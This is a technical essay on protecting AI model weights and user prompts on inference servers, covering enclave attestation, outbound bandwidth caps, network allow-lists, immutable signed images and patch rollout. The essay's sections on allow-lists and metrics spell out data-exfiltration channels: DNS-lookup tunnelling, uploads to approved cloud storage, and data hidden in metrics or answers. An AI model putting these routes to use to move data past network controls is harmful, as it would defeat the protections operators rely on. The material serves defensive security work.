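A program in an enclave has no screen and no disk for logs, so to help developers see why it crashed, AWS provides a debug mode that lets somebody on the parent read the enclave's console output. Anything the program prints to the console, including a prompt or a key, is then visible to the people the enclave is supposed to exclude.

When an enclave runs in debug mode, AWS replaces the measurements in its attestation with zeros. A key policy that lists the real measurements therefore refuses a debug enclave without a separate rule. This is better than Intel TDX's approach, which relies on the verifier to check for debug mode.

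The remaining danger is that a developer in a hurry will weaken the key policy. A test enclave in debug mode cannot get its key, and the quickest fix is to set the policy's expected measurements to zeros or to delete the condition on measurements. If a policy with zeros reaches production, the key service will release the key to any program that someone on the parent runs in debug mode. If the condition is gone, it will release the key to anyone with ordinary permission to use it. Using separate keys for testing and production prevents this with little effort.

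### GPUs and large models

An enclave gets only processor cores and memory from its parent. Because it cannot use a GPU, it is too slow to serve a large model. It can run small models, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* points readers to published examples of language model inference in Nitro Enclaves. In a large deployment, enclaves are better suited to small supporting jobs, such as the key handling, signing and isolated software builds that Automata suggests.

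For GPU machines, AWS offers instance attestation, introduced in September 2025. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a published summary of a conference talk, describes it as bringing enclave-like features to servers with GPUs and AI accelerators. The customer builds an "attestable" server image, with a hash that covers its entire contents, including applications and the boot process, according to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*. A security component called NitroTPM then signs the running machine's measurements. AWS's key service can compare them with a key's policy, but a customer who uses another company's key service has to write the code that receives and validates the attestation.

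Attested GPU servers lack some of an enclave's protections. An enclave has no network card, but an attested GPU server is an ordinary EC2 server with ordinary networking, so the customer has to close the network routes. AWS also notes that a lasting change to the software alters the measurements only after a restart, and an intruder who works purely in memory may leave them unaltered. The hash covers only the image, so it provides no evidence about the GPU's firmware.

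The customer can put its firewall rules inside the image, in AWS's network settings, or in both. Rules inside the image are part of what AWS measures, so a key service can refuse an image with looser rules, but an intruder with root access can switch them off while the machine is running. That intruder can't change rules in AWS's network settings, but an administrator can, without altering the attestation. If the customer uses both, an attacker has to compromise both the server and the network settings, and the extra work for the customer is small.

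### Anthropic's limits on outbound bandwidth

Removing the network is impractical for a company that serves its models over the internet. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had set preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. The limits were among more than 100 security controls that came with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards the company adopted when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes most of the controls as established practice at other security-conscious organisations, but the limits on outbound data as more unusual and experimental.

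Anthropic's limits on outbound traffic rely on the size of model weights. Unlike a password, which can be sent out over almost any connection, the weights of a frontier model are so large that stealing them takes either a fast connection or a long time. If the connection is slow enough, defenders have days or weeks to notice unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic aims to make it very difficult for an attacker to steal the weights before being detected, even if the attacker has otherwise badly compromised its systems.

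Limiting outbound traffic also keeps the critical mechanism small. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers the extreme case of a cap on the total data that inference servers can upload. Such a cap could hold even if an attacker controlled those servers completely, and it is relatively simple to enforce because a device outside the servers only has to count bytes. The trusted computing base for the secrecy of the weights could then exclude the inference engine and all its packages, though it would still include the device and everyone who can raise the cap.

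Anthropic reported that limiting outbound traffic also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because its engineers first had to find out which data was leaving and why.

### How long a theft takes

If the weights take up *W* bytes and the thief can send *R* bits a second, copying them takes 8*W*/*R* seconds. For one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, that gives:

| Rate available to the thief | Time to copy one terabyte |
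|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 32 megabits a second | 2.9 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |

If the defenders take a week to notice, a thief limited to 10 megabits a second will already have about three-quarters of the file, while one limited to 1 megabit a second will have less than 8%. Halving either the detection time or the bandwidth cap halves the amount stolen.

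The last row shows why the cap has to apply to the whole fleet. If each server had its own limit of 1 megabit a second, 1,000 compromised servers could together send a gigabit a second. An attacker may also shrink the file before sending it. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, and rounding the weights to 4 bits cuts the size and the copying time by three-quarters, usually with some loss of quality.

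The 32 megabits per second in the third row is the rate at which a busy service sends its own answers. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends 4 megabytes a second, and a lower cap would block some of that legitimate text. A thief who could use the whole allowance would send out a terabyte in 2.9 days.

A thief cannot use all of the allowed bandwidth without replacing every customer's answer with pieces of the model, and customers would complain within minutes, so the useful figure is how much a thief can take unnoticed. If the company sets the cap at 40 megabits per second to leave room for busy periods, the spare 8 megabits would carry a terabyte in about 12 days. If the thief instead replaces one answer in a hundred, the theft takes about 290 days, though a customer might well notice that too. A cap a little above normal traffic still helps, but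 somebody must watch for traffic that stays near the cap at quiet times of day.

Operators can also shrink the legitimate traffic. Seventeen bits are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷). If the protected servers sent token numbers and a machine outside converted them to text, a million tokens per second would need 17 megabits per second instead of 32. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take 5.4 days.

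Bandwidth limits do little to protect prompts, passwords, keys or research ideas, because these are small. At 1 megabit a second, a 1,000-token prompt of about 4 kilobytes leaves in 0.03 seconds, and a thief could take 2.7 million of them in a day. RAND made the same point in July 2026 about the algorithmic insights behind a model, which can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as a conversation or a visible screen. Bandwidth limits protect only large secrets, such as model weights, so a company that advertises them has not shown that its customers' requests are private.

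### The limits since 2025

Anthropic still limits outbound traffic. In its February 2026 risk report, it lists these limits first among ten notable controls and says they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. At 10 megabits a second, for example, transferring three terabytes would take about four weeks. Anthropic has not published its actual limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a transfer from its real systems would take.

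Anthropic released its next risk report in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the ten controls still include the limits on outbound traffic, but Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The limits may therefore have exceptions that the public does not know about. Withholding them is defensible, since a list of exceptions would help thieves, but it means outsiders have to trust Anthropic about how strong the limits are.

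Both reports exclude from ASL-3's scope states with new methods of attack and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The commentary adds that Anthropic expects protecting the weights to get harder, because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers with uneven security, and every new site has outbound connections to limit. The company also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as it closes easier ways to get at the model's abilities.

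In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound traffic a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems, in case those became necessary. In May 2026 it wrote in its public roadmap that after early discussions it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the first phase of the work to September. By 19 October, according to the roadmap, it had built prototype environments, though without matching physical security, and run workloads in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity. It now plans to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

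Another project on the roadmap may do more to secure the path that has to stay open. Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Its stated purpose is to protect the integrity of the answers, but it should also make it harder to smuggle data out in place of answers, because stolen data would not match what the model would have produced. As part of this work, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far caught one harmless glitch.

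### RAND on rate limits and isolation

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Limits on output rate first appear at level 4, which should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. RAND wants hardware to enforce these limits because at this level it no longer trusts software or general-purpose equipment at critical points. An attacker who can break into a server may also be able to break into a software firewall. Anthropic describes its own limits only as "network-level restrictions".

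Level 5, meant to defend against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, requires stored weights to be kept on a completely isolated network. RAND made an exception for weights in production use and said that serving models at this level needed more research.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some thought them an incredibly useful way to prevent theft that would hardly affect legitimate use. Others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming that use. Judging by the sums, both groups could be right about different systems. A research cluster that holds the weights and sends out only charts and short logs can work under a very low cap, which protects it well. A popular public service sends so much text that any workable cap would still let a thief send out a fair amount of data. A company with both should limit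 them separately, since a shared cap high enough for the public service would barely protect the research cluster.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) returns to isolation. It proposes purpose-built level 5 sites that use data diodes, hardware links that carry data in one direction only. A diode that brings in requests cannot carry anything out, so engineers can concentrate on the separate link for answers. RAND said in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible, but it now says such sites can be built with proven technology. Because the sites have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. That leaves most commercial services with the narrower network path.

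### Sorting a model server's routes

Servers tend to accumulate network routes because each one was convenient when somebody set it up, but a server that only runs one model needs few of them.

| Route | Decision | What the server uses instead, or may still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Package downloads at run time | Close | Packages already in the image |
| General internet access | Close | Nothing |
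| Third-party telemetry | Close | The operator's own metrics collector |
| Remote login | Close | A new image when something needs repair |
| Key service | Narrow to a list | One named service, mainly at startup |
| Storage | Narrow to a list | Read-only access to the encrypted weights |
| Metrics | Narrow to a list | One internal collector, with fixed fields |
| Requests and answers | Keep | An encrypted path with limits on size and rate |

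Closing a route often reveals a program that was using it. Inference engines can download model files from Hugging Face, a public repository, when they start, and a server that depends on this will fail once the route is closed. vLLM also sends anonymous usage statistics to its developers unless the operator turns this off. The statistics are harmless, but an intruder can also use the route left open for them. Engineers can find most of these dependencies by starting the image on a test network with no outside connection and seeing what breaks.

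The routes in the middle of the table can be restricted to carry much less data. If a server reports 20 numbers of 8 bytes each every ten seconds, an intruder who filled every field with stolen data could send out 1.4 megabytes a day. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take nearly 2,000 years, but each day's metrics could still carry about 350 prompts of 4 kilobytes. Reporting fewer fields and rounding the numbers would reduce this further, but would make the metrics less useful to the staff who rely on them.

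Access to storage should have the strictest limits, because storage is designed to move large files quickly. A server that loads weights needs only read access. Anthropic's February report lists a related control that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, so a thief cannot use a valid stolen credential from his own machine.

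A model that searches the web or calls other companies' services needs more routes than the table allows. It is safer to run those tools on a separate machine, so that the server with the weights keeps its short list of allowed routes. The content of each query still leaves the deployment, as it does with WhatsApp's web search.

### Allow-lists, name lookup and proxies

An allow-list specifies the destinations a server may contact and blocks everything else. A list of forbidden destinations is nearly useless against theft, because an attacker can rent a new address in minutes.

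The list of approved destinations is hard to write because a simple firewall filters by IP address, and cloud services change their addresses and share them among thousands of customers. If the list includes a cloud provider's whole storage service, an intruder can open an account there and upload stolen files, and the firewall will allow it because the destination is approved. The rule has to name the company's own storage location, and a component that can interpret storage requests has to enforce it.

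Name lookup is the route that operators most often forget. Before a server can contact a destination by name, it must get the address from a directory service called a resolver. If the resolver has no stored answer, it sends the query to the server responsible for that domain, which may belong to an attacker. The attacker can put stolen data in a name and look it up, and the resolver will deliver the data even if the firewall blocks every direct connection. AWS's security groups, the firewall rules that most of its customers use, do not filter lookups sent to Amazon's own resolver.

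A DNS name can have at most 253 characters, which leaves room for roughly 140 bytes of data. Sending out a 4-kilobyte prompt takes about 30 lookups, few enough to go unnoticed, while a terabyte would take about 7 billion. DNS lookups are therefore mainly a threat to prompts, passwords and keys. The operator can configure the resolver to answer only for names on the allow-list, or put the few addresses a server needs in its image and turn DNS lookup off.

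Proxies, which make connections on behalf of other machines, are a common way to enforce an allow-list by name. Without decrypting the traffic, a proxy can identify the service a server is contacting but not the account it is using or the data it sends. Decryption allows much finer rules, but the proxy then holds the plaintext and joins the trusted computing base. For connections that carry prompts, the operator should prefer a proxy that does not decrypt. For storage, the operator can encrypt files before they reach a decrypting proxy, so that it can inspect the requests without access to the files' contents.

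Operators also have to consider what the machines on the approved list can reach. An internal package mirror may fetch anything from the internet on request, and a metrics collector may forward its data to an outside company. If a model server can make either of them contact any address it specifies, the server effectively has internet access. Operators can check for this by reviewing each listed machine and then trying to send a harmless test file out through it.

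## Rebuilding and signing images instead of patching running servers

Closing a model server's remote login and package downloads also prevents anyone from installing security fixes on it. To patch a conventional server, somebody logs in or sends a command to a management program, and a package manager running with administrator privileges overwrites the faulty files. Anyone who can do that can also install a program that copies prompts. Engineers can configure the server to accept only signed packages, but an administrator with full privileges can switch that rule off.

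Patching in place also makes attestation less useful. AWS's measurements do not show a fix made to a running server, and if the fix survives a restart, the key service withholds the server's keys. The operator must therefore put each fix in a new image, approve its measurements and replace the servers running the old one. Engineers call such images immutable because nobody changes them after building them.

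### Bottlerocket's read-only system

Bottlerocket is an open-source, AWS-sponsored Linux system for servers that only run containers. It supports NVIDIA GPUs, so it can host an inference engine. According to AWS's *Security features of Bottlerocket, an open source Linux-based operating system*, the image has no shell, package manager or scripting-language interpreters. Any extra software has to run in a container.

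The Linux feature dm-verity protects the read-only filesystem that holds the operating system's files. During the build, a program hashes each block of the filesystem, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. Changing any block changes the root hash. With 4,096-byte blocks and 32-byte hashes, each block can hold 128 hashes, so a filesystem of about a gigabyte needs three layers of hashes above its 262,144 blocks. The kernel can then check any block with four hash calculations instead of hashing the whole disk. According to *Restricted Filesystem*, a page of Bottlerocket's documentation, the kernel restarts the machine if the root hash no longer matches.

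An attacker who could also replace the root hash would defeat this check. Bottlerocket's *Chain of Trust* describes how Secure Boot, a feature of modern server firmware, protects the hash. The firmware holds a Bottlerocket certificate and uses it to verify the first startup program. That program verifies the next one, which verifies the kernel and the configuration file that contains the root hash. Startup stops if any signature is wrong.

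Many Linux systems use a Microsoft certificate for the first of these checks. Microsoft uses it to sign startup programs for all Linux distributions, so firmware that accepts it will start any of them. Bottlerocket uses its own certificate instead, which removes the other distributions from the trusted computing base.

All these checks happen inside the server and give an outsider no evidence. AWS's instructions for building images that can be attested remotely use Amazon Linux 2023 instead of Bottlerocket, along with an image-building tool called KIWI NG. They also recommend a read-only filesystem and dm-verity, as in Bottlerocket, so that every restart returns the server to the attested state. Bottlerocket lets a customer run a fleet without patching it, but a customer who needs attestation has to build something similar on another base.

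### Updates to a second partition

A Bottlerocket disk has one active system partition and one spare. As Bottlerocket's *In-Place Updates* explains, the server checks for a release, writes the complete new image to the spare partition and restarts from it. If the new version fails, the operator can return to the old one in a single step. A conventional update that fails halfway can leave a mix of old and new packages that someone has to repair by hand. According to AWS's *Bottlerocket FAQs*, feature releases usually come every six to eight weeks, with security fixes in between when necessary.

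The server also has to check that an update is genuine. Each image contains a list of trusted keys. That list is signed with several keys, which makes it harder for an attacker to replace. A second signed list gives the hash of every file in the update repository, and the server rejects any file not on it. Servers can update in waves, so a faulty release reaches only some of them at first. A company that builds its own version of Bottlerocket has to manage its own signing keys, and its servers no longer accept AWS's official images.

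Operators can also replace the whole server, which Bottlerocket's *Updates* lists as the alternative to updating in place. Replacement is better for a model server because an in-place update keeps the settings stored on the data partition. Bottlerocket holds the Linux configuration folder in memory, so changes there disappear at a restart, but settings made through its management interface persist. An intruder who reaches that interface can make the server run a highly privileged container from any source, and that setting would presumably survive a restart. Bottlerocket's access rules block ordinary containers from the interface, even when they run as root.

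### The container that brings the administrator back

Bottlerocket has two containers for administration. On its standard AWS versions, the control container runs by default, and an administrator can open a session in it through AWS's remote management service. From there, the administrator can start the admin container, which is off by default, and run a command that opens a root shell on the host. Bottlerocket's *Shell-less Host* adds that a Kubernetes administrator can get comparable access by starting a specially configured container.

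Removing the shell from the image therefore does not remove administrators from the trusted computing base, which still includes everyone whose AWS permissions allow a session in the control container. The admin container is also easy to enable by accident. AWS's *Create nodes with optimized Bottlerocket AMIs* notes that supplying an SSH key when creating a group of servers enables the admin container, and advises against using that container in production.

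The operator can disable Bottlerocket's admin and control containers, but the same settings can enable them again. A reply in the GitHub thread *Admin Container available by default, but doc says disabled* says that no default setting makes the admin container impossible to start, and suggests building a custom control container. An image without either container would be safer for a server that handles prompts. Operators don't need either one to replace servers, since each new server starts with the updated image.

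Talos Linux, from Sidero Labs, goes further, with fewer than 50 binaries and no shell or SSH. Administrators manage it only through an interface that requires certificates from both sides. A single file configures the whole machine, and Kubernetes and the operating system upgrade together as one image that the operator can roll back. There is "nothing to log into", as Sidero Labs advertises, but anyone who holds credentials for the interface can still change what the machine runs and needs the same scrutiny as someone with a root shell.

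### One security fix, from advisory to fleet

Suppose a company runs 500 model servers, and researchers disclose a flaw in its inference engine like the one NEAR AI had to fix in SGLang. The fix reaches the servers as follows.

1. An engineer reads the advisory and finds out which images contain the faulty version. This takes minutes if the company keeps a list of the components in each image, and much longer if it does not.
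2. The engineer changes the version and hash of the engine in the source files, and a second person reviews the change.
3. The build system makes a complete new image. In AWS's process with KIWI NG, a script also calculates the AWS reference measurements during the build.
4. The company tests the image on a few machines with weights that are not secret. The tests include rare requests, as well as tampered copies of the image that the key service should refuse.
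5. The people or systems that hold the signing keys sign the release.
6. The company publishes the release in a transparency log, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute. If the flaw is still secret, the company can log the image's hash immediately and publish the source later.
7. A key-release administrator adds the new measurements to the policy.
8. The company replaces the servers in batches. It stops sending new requests to a batch and lets the current ones finish, which engineers call draining. The replacements then start, attest and load the weights.
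9. The administrator removes the old measurements from the policy, and client software stops accepting the old release.

Between steps 7 and 9, the key service still accepts the flawed image. But if the administrator revokes the old measurements early, a server still running the old image cannot reload its weights if it crashes during the rollout. Revocation also prevents rollback, since a server running the old image would get no key. For a serious flaw, the company should probably revoke the old image as soon as the last server has switched to the new one, and fix any new problem with another release.

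Revocation does not stop a running server, which already has the weights in memory and doesn't need the key again. The company therefore also has to confirm that every old server has shut down.

How much work revocation takes depends on how the company wrote its policy. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* describes two methods. In one, the policy names the exact image by two measurements, one of its startup program and one of the startup command. These identify the whole image because hashes inside the startup program determine what other software can load. The company then has to edit the policy for every release.

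Alternatively, the policy can accept any image signed under a particular certificate. Routine updates then require no policy edits, but every image the company ever signed under that certificate remains acceptable. To shut out one old image, the company has to create a new certificate, put it in the policy and update the images it still wants to use. Whoever holds the signing key can also approve any image alone. Naming exact images is safer for a server with valuable weights, and the extra edit takes a few minutes.

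AWS's sample policy also requires the request to come from a server with a particular role in the customer's account. An attacker who copied the approved image to another account would fail that test.

### How long the rollout takes

Suppose the company replaces 25 of its 500 servers at a time. Draining takes 10 minutes, and each new server loads one terabyte of weights at 2 gigabytes a second, which takes 500 seconds. With *N* servers in batches of *b*, a draining time *d*, weights of size *W* and a loading rate *r*, the total is:

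*T* = (*N* / *b*) × (*d* + *W* / *r*)

The 20 batches take 18.3 minutes each, so the rollout takes about 6.1 hours. This estimate excludes building, testing and starting the operating system. Larger batches shorten the rollout but take more servers out of service at once.

| Servers in a batch | Capacity out of service | Rollout time | Time if storage supplies at most 50 gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
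| 5 | 1% | 30.6 hours | 30.6 hours |
| 25 | 5% | 6.1 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 50 | 10% | 3.1 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 | 20% | 1.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 250 | 50% | 0.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

The last column matters because the servers in a batch usually load from the same storage. At 2 gigabytes a second each, 25 servers draw 50 gigabytes a second. If the storage can supply no more than that, loading 500 terabytes takes 2.8 hours even in larger batches, which save only draining time. A company that wants faster emergency fixes may therefore benefit more from faster storage than from spare servers.

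If traffic falls at night and the company needs only 60% of its servers, it can replace 200 at a time and finish in 55 minutes, provided the storage keeps up. Replacing a few servers first and watching them for an hour is still sensible, because a faulty image that reaches the whole fleet causes an outage that nobody can repair by logging in.

### Whether six hours is fast enough

Attackers can be nearly as quick. *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), by the security company Sysdig, describes a flaw in LMDeploy, another inference engine. Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit it 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. A company with the 6.1-hour rollout would have had 6.4 hours for everything else, from reading the advisory to approving the new measurements. A practised team could meet that deadline, but not if it had to wait for a weekly release meeting.

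The LMDeploy project had posted its own advisory in its code repository three days earlier. A company that watched the repository would have had about 84 hours before the first attempt Sysdig recorded. Following the projects behind a few critical packages takes little effort, and here it would have gained far more time than any change to the rollout.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), groups them by the time between a flaw's publication and the earliest evidence that someone had exploited it.

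| Earliest evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication, or still unpublished | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to a year after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

No rollout is fast enough for the first group, because the attacks began before most defenders could have known about the flaw. Limits on outbound traffic are more useful against those attacks. For the last two groups, which make up 61% of the total, somebody has to rebuild the image, but it hardly matters whether the rollout takes six hours or sixty. Speed makes the most difference for the 15% in between. These figures cover all kinds of software, a third of it for managing websites, and only 28 of the flaws were in AI products.

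Other sources report a faster pace. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attackers exploited flaws an average of a week before the patch. Garrity's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. The mean and median are compatible because a few flaws that attackers exploit long before publication can pull a mean below zero without changing the median much, and Kutscher's company, Mandiant, mostly investigates serious intrusions.

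It is less clear whether exploitation is increasing. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Garrity found that the number exploited within a month of publication had stayed at roughly 200, even though the number of published flaws had grown sharply. Rapid7 counted only severe flaws, which may explain the difference. The case to plan for is a severe flaw that anyone on the internet can reach, which a company should be able to fix within hours.

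### Live kernel patching

A live patch can correct faulty functions in a running Linux kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch*, the patch is a kernel module, which is code the kernel loads while running, and it contains corrected versions of those functions. When a program calls an old function, the kernel redirects the call to the new version before any of the old code runs. The kernel moves each task to the new code when the task is not in the middle of an affected function. Moving all tasks usually takes a few seconds, but one stuck task can delay it indefinitely.

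According to *Kernel Live Patching on AL2023*, AWS supplies live patches for Amazon Linux on a best-effort basis, for up to three months after each kernel version's release, and cannot fix every flaw this way. Live patching covers only the kernel, so it would not have fixed the flaws in SGLang and LMDeploy.

| | New image | Live patch |
|---|---|---|
| What it can fix | Anything in the image | Many kernel functions |
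| Time to take effect | Hours across a fleet | Seconds on each server |
| Measurements | Change, so the policy needs an update | Stay the same until a restart |
| What a verifier learns | The server started with the fix | Nothing about the fix |
| Additional trusted parties | None | Anyone who can load code into the running kernel |

AWS's measurements describe how a server started, so a server patched while running produces the same attestation as an unpatched one. The kernel's reported version number also stays the same, so a key service cannot require the patch. After a restart, a server with a read-only filesystem returns to the flawed kernel, while one that saved the patch to disk no longer matches its approved measurements.

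Linux can also measure files while it runs. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, in the IMA documentation, describes a feature that records a hash of each measured file and keeps a cumulative hash of those records in a security chip, which can sign it. A verifier could use these records to check whether a server had loaded a particular patch, but it would need a list of every file the server may legitimately load. The conditions AWS describes for its own key service do not include this cumulative hash, so a customer would probably have to write the verifier.

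The larger objection to live patching is that somebody must be allowed to load kernel code on the server, which is more access than most administrators need. Under the stricter of Bottlerocket's standard kernel settings, only modules from the image can load, so a live patch that arrived later would fail. Live patching is reasonable on a host that cannot read the guest's memory, but inside the guest that holds the prompts, it restores the access that the operator removed.

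### What operators give up

Debugging is harder without a login. An engineer can try to reproduce the fault on a test server, using an image with debugging tools, but that image has different measurements, so the key service will not give it the real weights. Some faults appear only under real traffic, and engineers then need another release for each field they add to the logs, as on Apple's nodes. If each build takes two hours, five attempts take more than a working day, while an engineer with a debugger might have found the fault in minutes.

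Operators also cannot make an urgent configuration fix on a running server. They can prepare by building a few switches into the server image, such as one that turns off picture uploads if the code that handles them proves unsafe. Each switch is set from outside the image, so the image must allow only settings that cannot weaken its protection. A proxy in front of the servers can also block a dangerous kind of request while operators prepare the new image.

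Images also go stale. A conventional server can install security updates automatically every night, but an immutable one stays as it was built, and its signature and attestation remain valid even as people discover more flaws in it. Rebuilding every week, even when nobody has changed the source, brings in routine fixes and keeps staff in practice for emergencies. Approvals that expire after a few weeks would force the company to rebuild regularly, but it would then need a reliable process for renewing them, because a missed deadline could leave servers without keys.

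Firmware is harder to manage because the model owner often does not control it. If the cloud provider updates firmware that the attestation covers, guests that restart afterwards may fail the key policy. To prevent this, the provider has to announce the new measurements in advance, and the model owner has to allow them before the update and revoke the old ones later. AWS avoids the problem by reporting constant values for the startup code it controls. Customers' policies keep working through AWS's updates, but customers can't learn anything about that code from the attestation.

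### What they gain

Servers patched by hand gradually diverge, which engineers call drift. One might miss a patch because it was offline, while another might still have a debugging tool from last spring. If an operator starts 500 servers from the same image, they can test one configuration and know what the other servers contain. Attestation depends on this uniformity, since a key policy cannot list 500 slightly different machines.

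Restarting from a fixed image also removes an intruder whose code exists only in memory. AWS suggests replacing hosts periodically for this reason, even when there is no update to install. Kutscher reports that attackers in Mandiant's 2025 investigations had stayed undetected for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. Weekly replacement would interrupt most stays of that length. However, an intruder can return through the same flaw until somebody fixes it, or use credentials stolen earlier.

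An intruder may also be in a part of the system that isn't replaced. Mandiant found malware that survived restarts on network appliances, where it had remained for nearly 400 days in some cases. Replacing a server also destroys evidence. An operator that suspects a break-in should isolate the server and preserve what evidence it can before shutting the server down. Preserving evidence is difficult when the hardware encrypts the memory and nobody can log in.

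### The people and systems that remain

Even with no administrators on the servers, the trusted computing base includes the source code reviewers, the build system and whoever holds the signing key. An administrator with one stolen password might alter a few machines, but a malicious image reaches all 500. The operator accepts this concentration of risk because people can inspect an image before it runs but can't inspect every command an administrator types.

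Review by a second person protects against one dishonest engineer, but not against a build system that adds code the reviewers never saw. With reproducible builds, several parties build the same source on separate machines and compare the hashes, which will differ unless an attacker compromises all the machines. WhatsApp's service did not have reproducible builds at its first audit, and many other systems lack them, because small differences such as timestamps, file order and folder names change the hash.

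Nix, a tool that builds software from an exact list of inputs, avoids many of these differences. The forum post *AWS Announces EC2 Instance Attestation; Day one support for NixOS* describes a Nix-based builder that produces bit-for-bit identical, attestable AWS images. Matching hashes don't show that the source is safe, though, and they will also match if everyone uses the same compromised compiler.

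Where independent rebuilding is impractical, a signed build record is the next best evidence. SLSA, an industry framework for securing software builds, calls this record provenance. The record identifies the source, the build service and the resulting file. At SLSA's stricter levels, the build service signs the record with a key that the build steps cannot access. LiteLLM's build system lacked this separation when attackers stole its publishing passwords. CNCF's *Security Self-Assessment* for Flatcar, another container operating system, says that its images include SLSA provenance for all their software and that each release has a signed component list. Checking provenance catches a file that bypassed the build service, but the service itself stays in the trusted computing base.

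The signing key is the most attractive target because a thief can use it from anywhere. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, eliminates the long-lived key. The build system proves its identity to a login provider, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs the image and records the signature in a public log. Someone who breaks in the next day finds no key to steal, but an attacker who controls the build system during a release can still sign images. The login provider also becomes another trusted party.

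A company can also require several people to sign. Suppose that each of three signers independently has a 1% chance of losing their key to an attacker in a given year. If any two signatures are enough, the chance that an attacker gets at least two keys is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. If each signer is independently unreachable 10% of the time, relying on a single signer would delay 10% of urgent fixes, requiring two of three would delay 2.8%, and requiring all three would delay 27%.

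Those figures hold only if the signers check different things. If all three sign whatever file the build system sends them, an attacker needs to compromise only the build system. Shared signing works best with reproducible builds, where each signer rebuilds the image on their own machine and signs only if the hash matches.

A transparency log covers the remaining risk, because anyone attempting a secret release would have to log it publicly. The company should monitor its own log as closely as outsiders do, since only the company knows which releases it meant to make. An entry that no employee recognises probably means somebody has stolen a key or taken over the build system. The key service can also require proof that an image is in the log before it provides a key, so nobody can skip logging in a hurry.

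### Why GPU drivers are hard to reproduce

GPU servers make reproducible builds harder. NVIDIA publishes the source of its Linux kernel modules, but not of the firmware that runs on the GPU or of many of the libraries that inference engines use. An outsider who rebuilds the image can confirm that these closed-source files match the ones NVIDIA distributes, but cannot build them from source. NVIDIA therefore stays in the trusted computing base no matter how carefully the operator builds the rest.

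The open modules have to match the kernel, so a kernel fix usually means recompiling and retesting the driver. Linux builds that sign their modules also create a new signing key each time unless the builder supplies one, so two builds of identical source differ. Reviewers can get around this by comparing the unsigned modules.

Inference engines often compile some of their GPU code when they start, and may time several versions on the GPU to choose the fastest. The image's measurements cover the compiler and its input but not the compiled code, which can differ between two healthy servers. If everything is compiled when the image is built, the measurements cover that code too. The timing results can still vary between builds, so the operator has to record the chosen versions once and keep them with the source.
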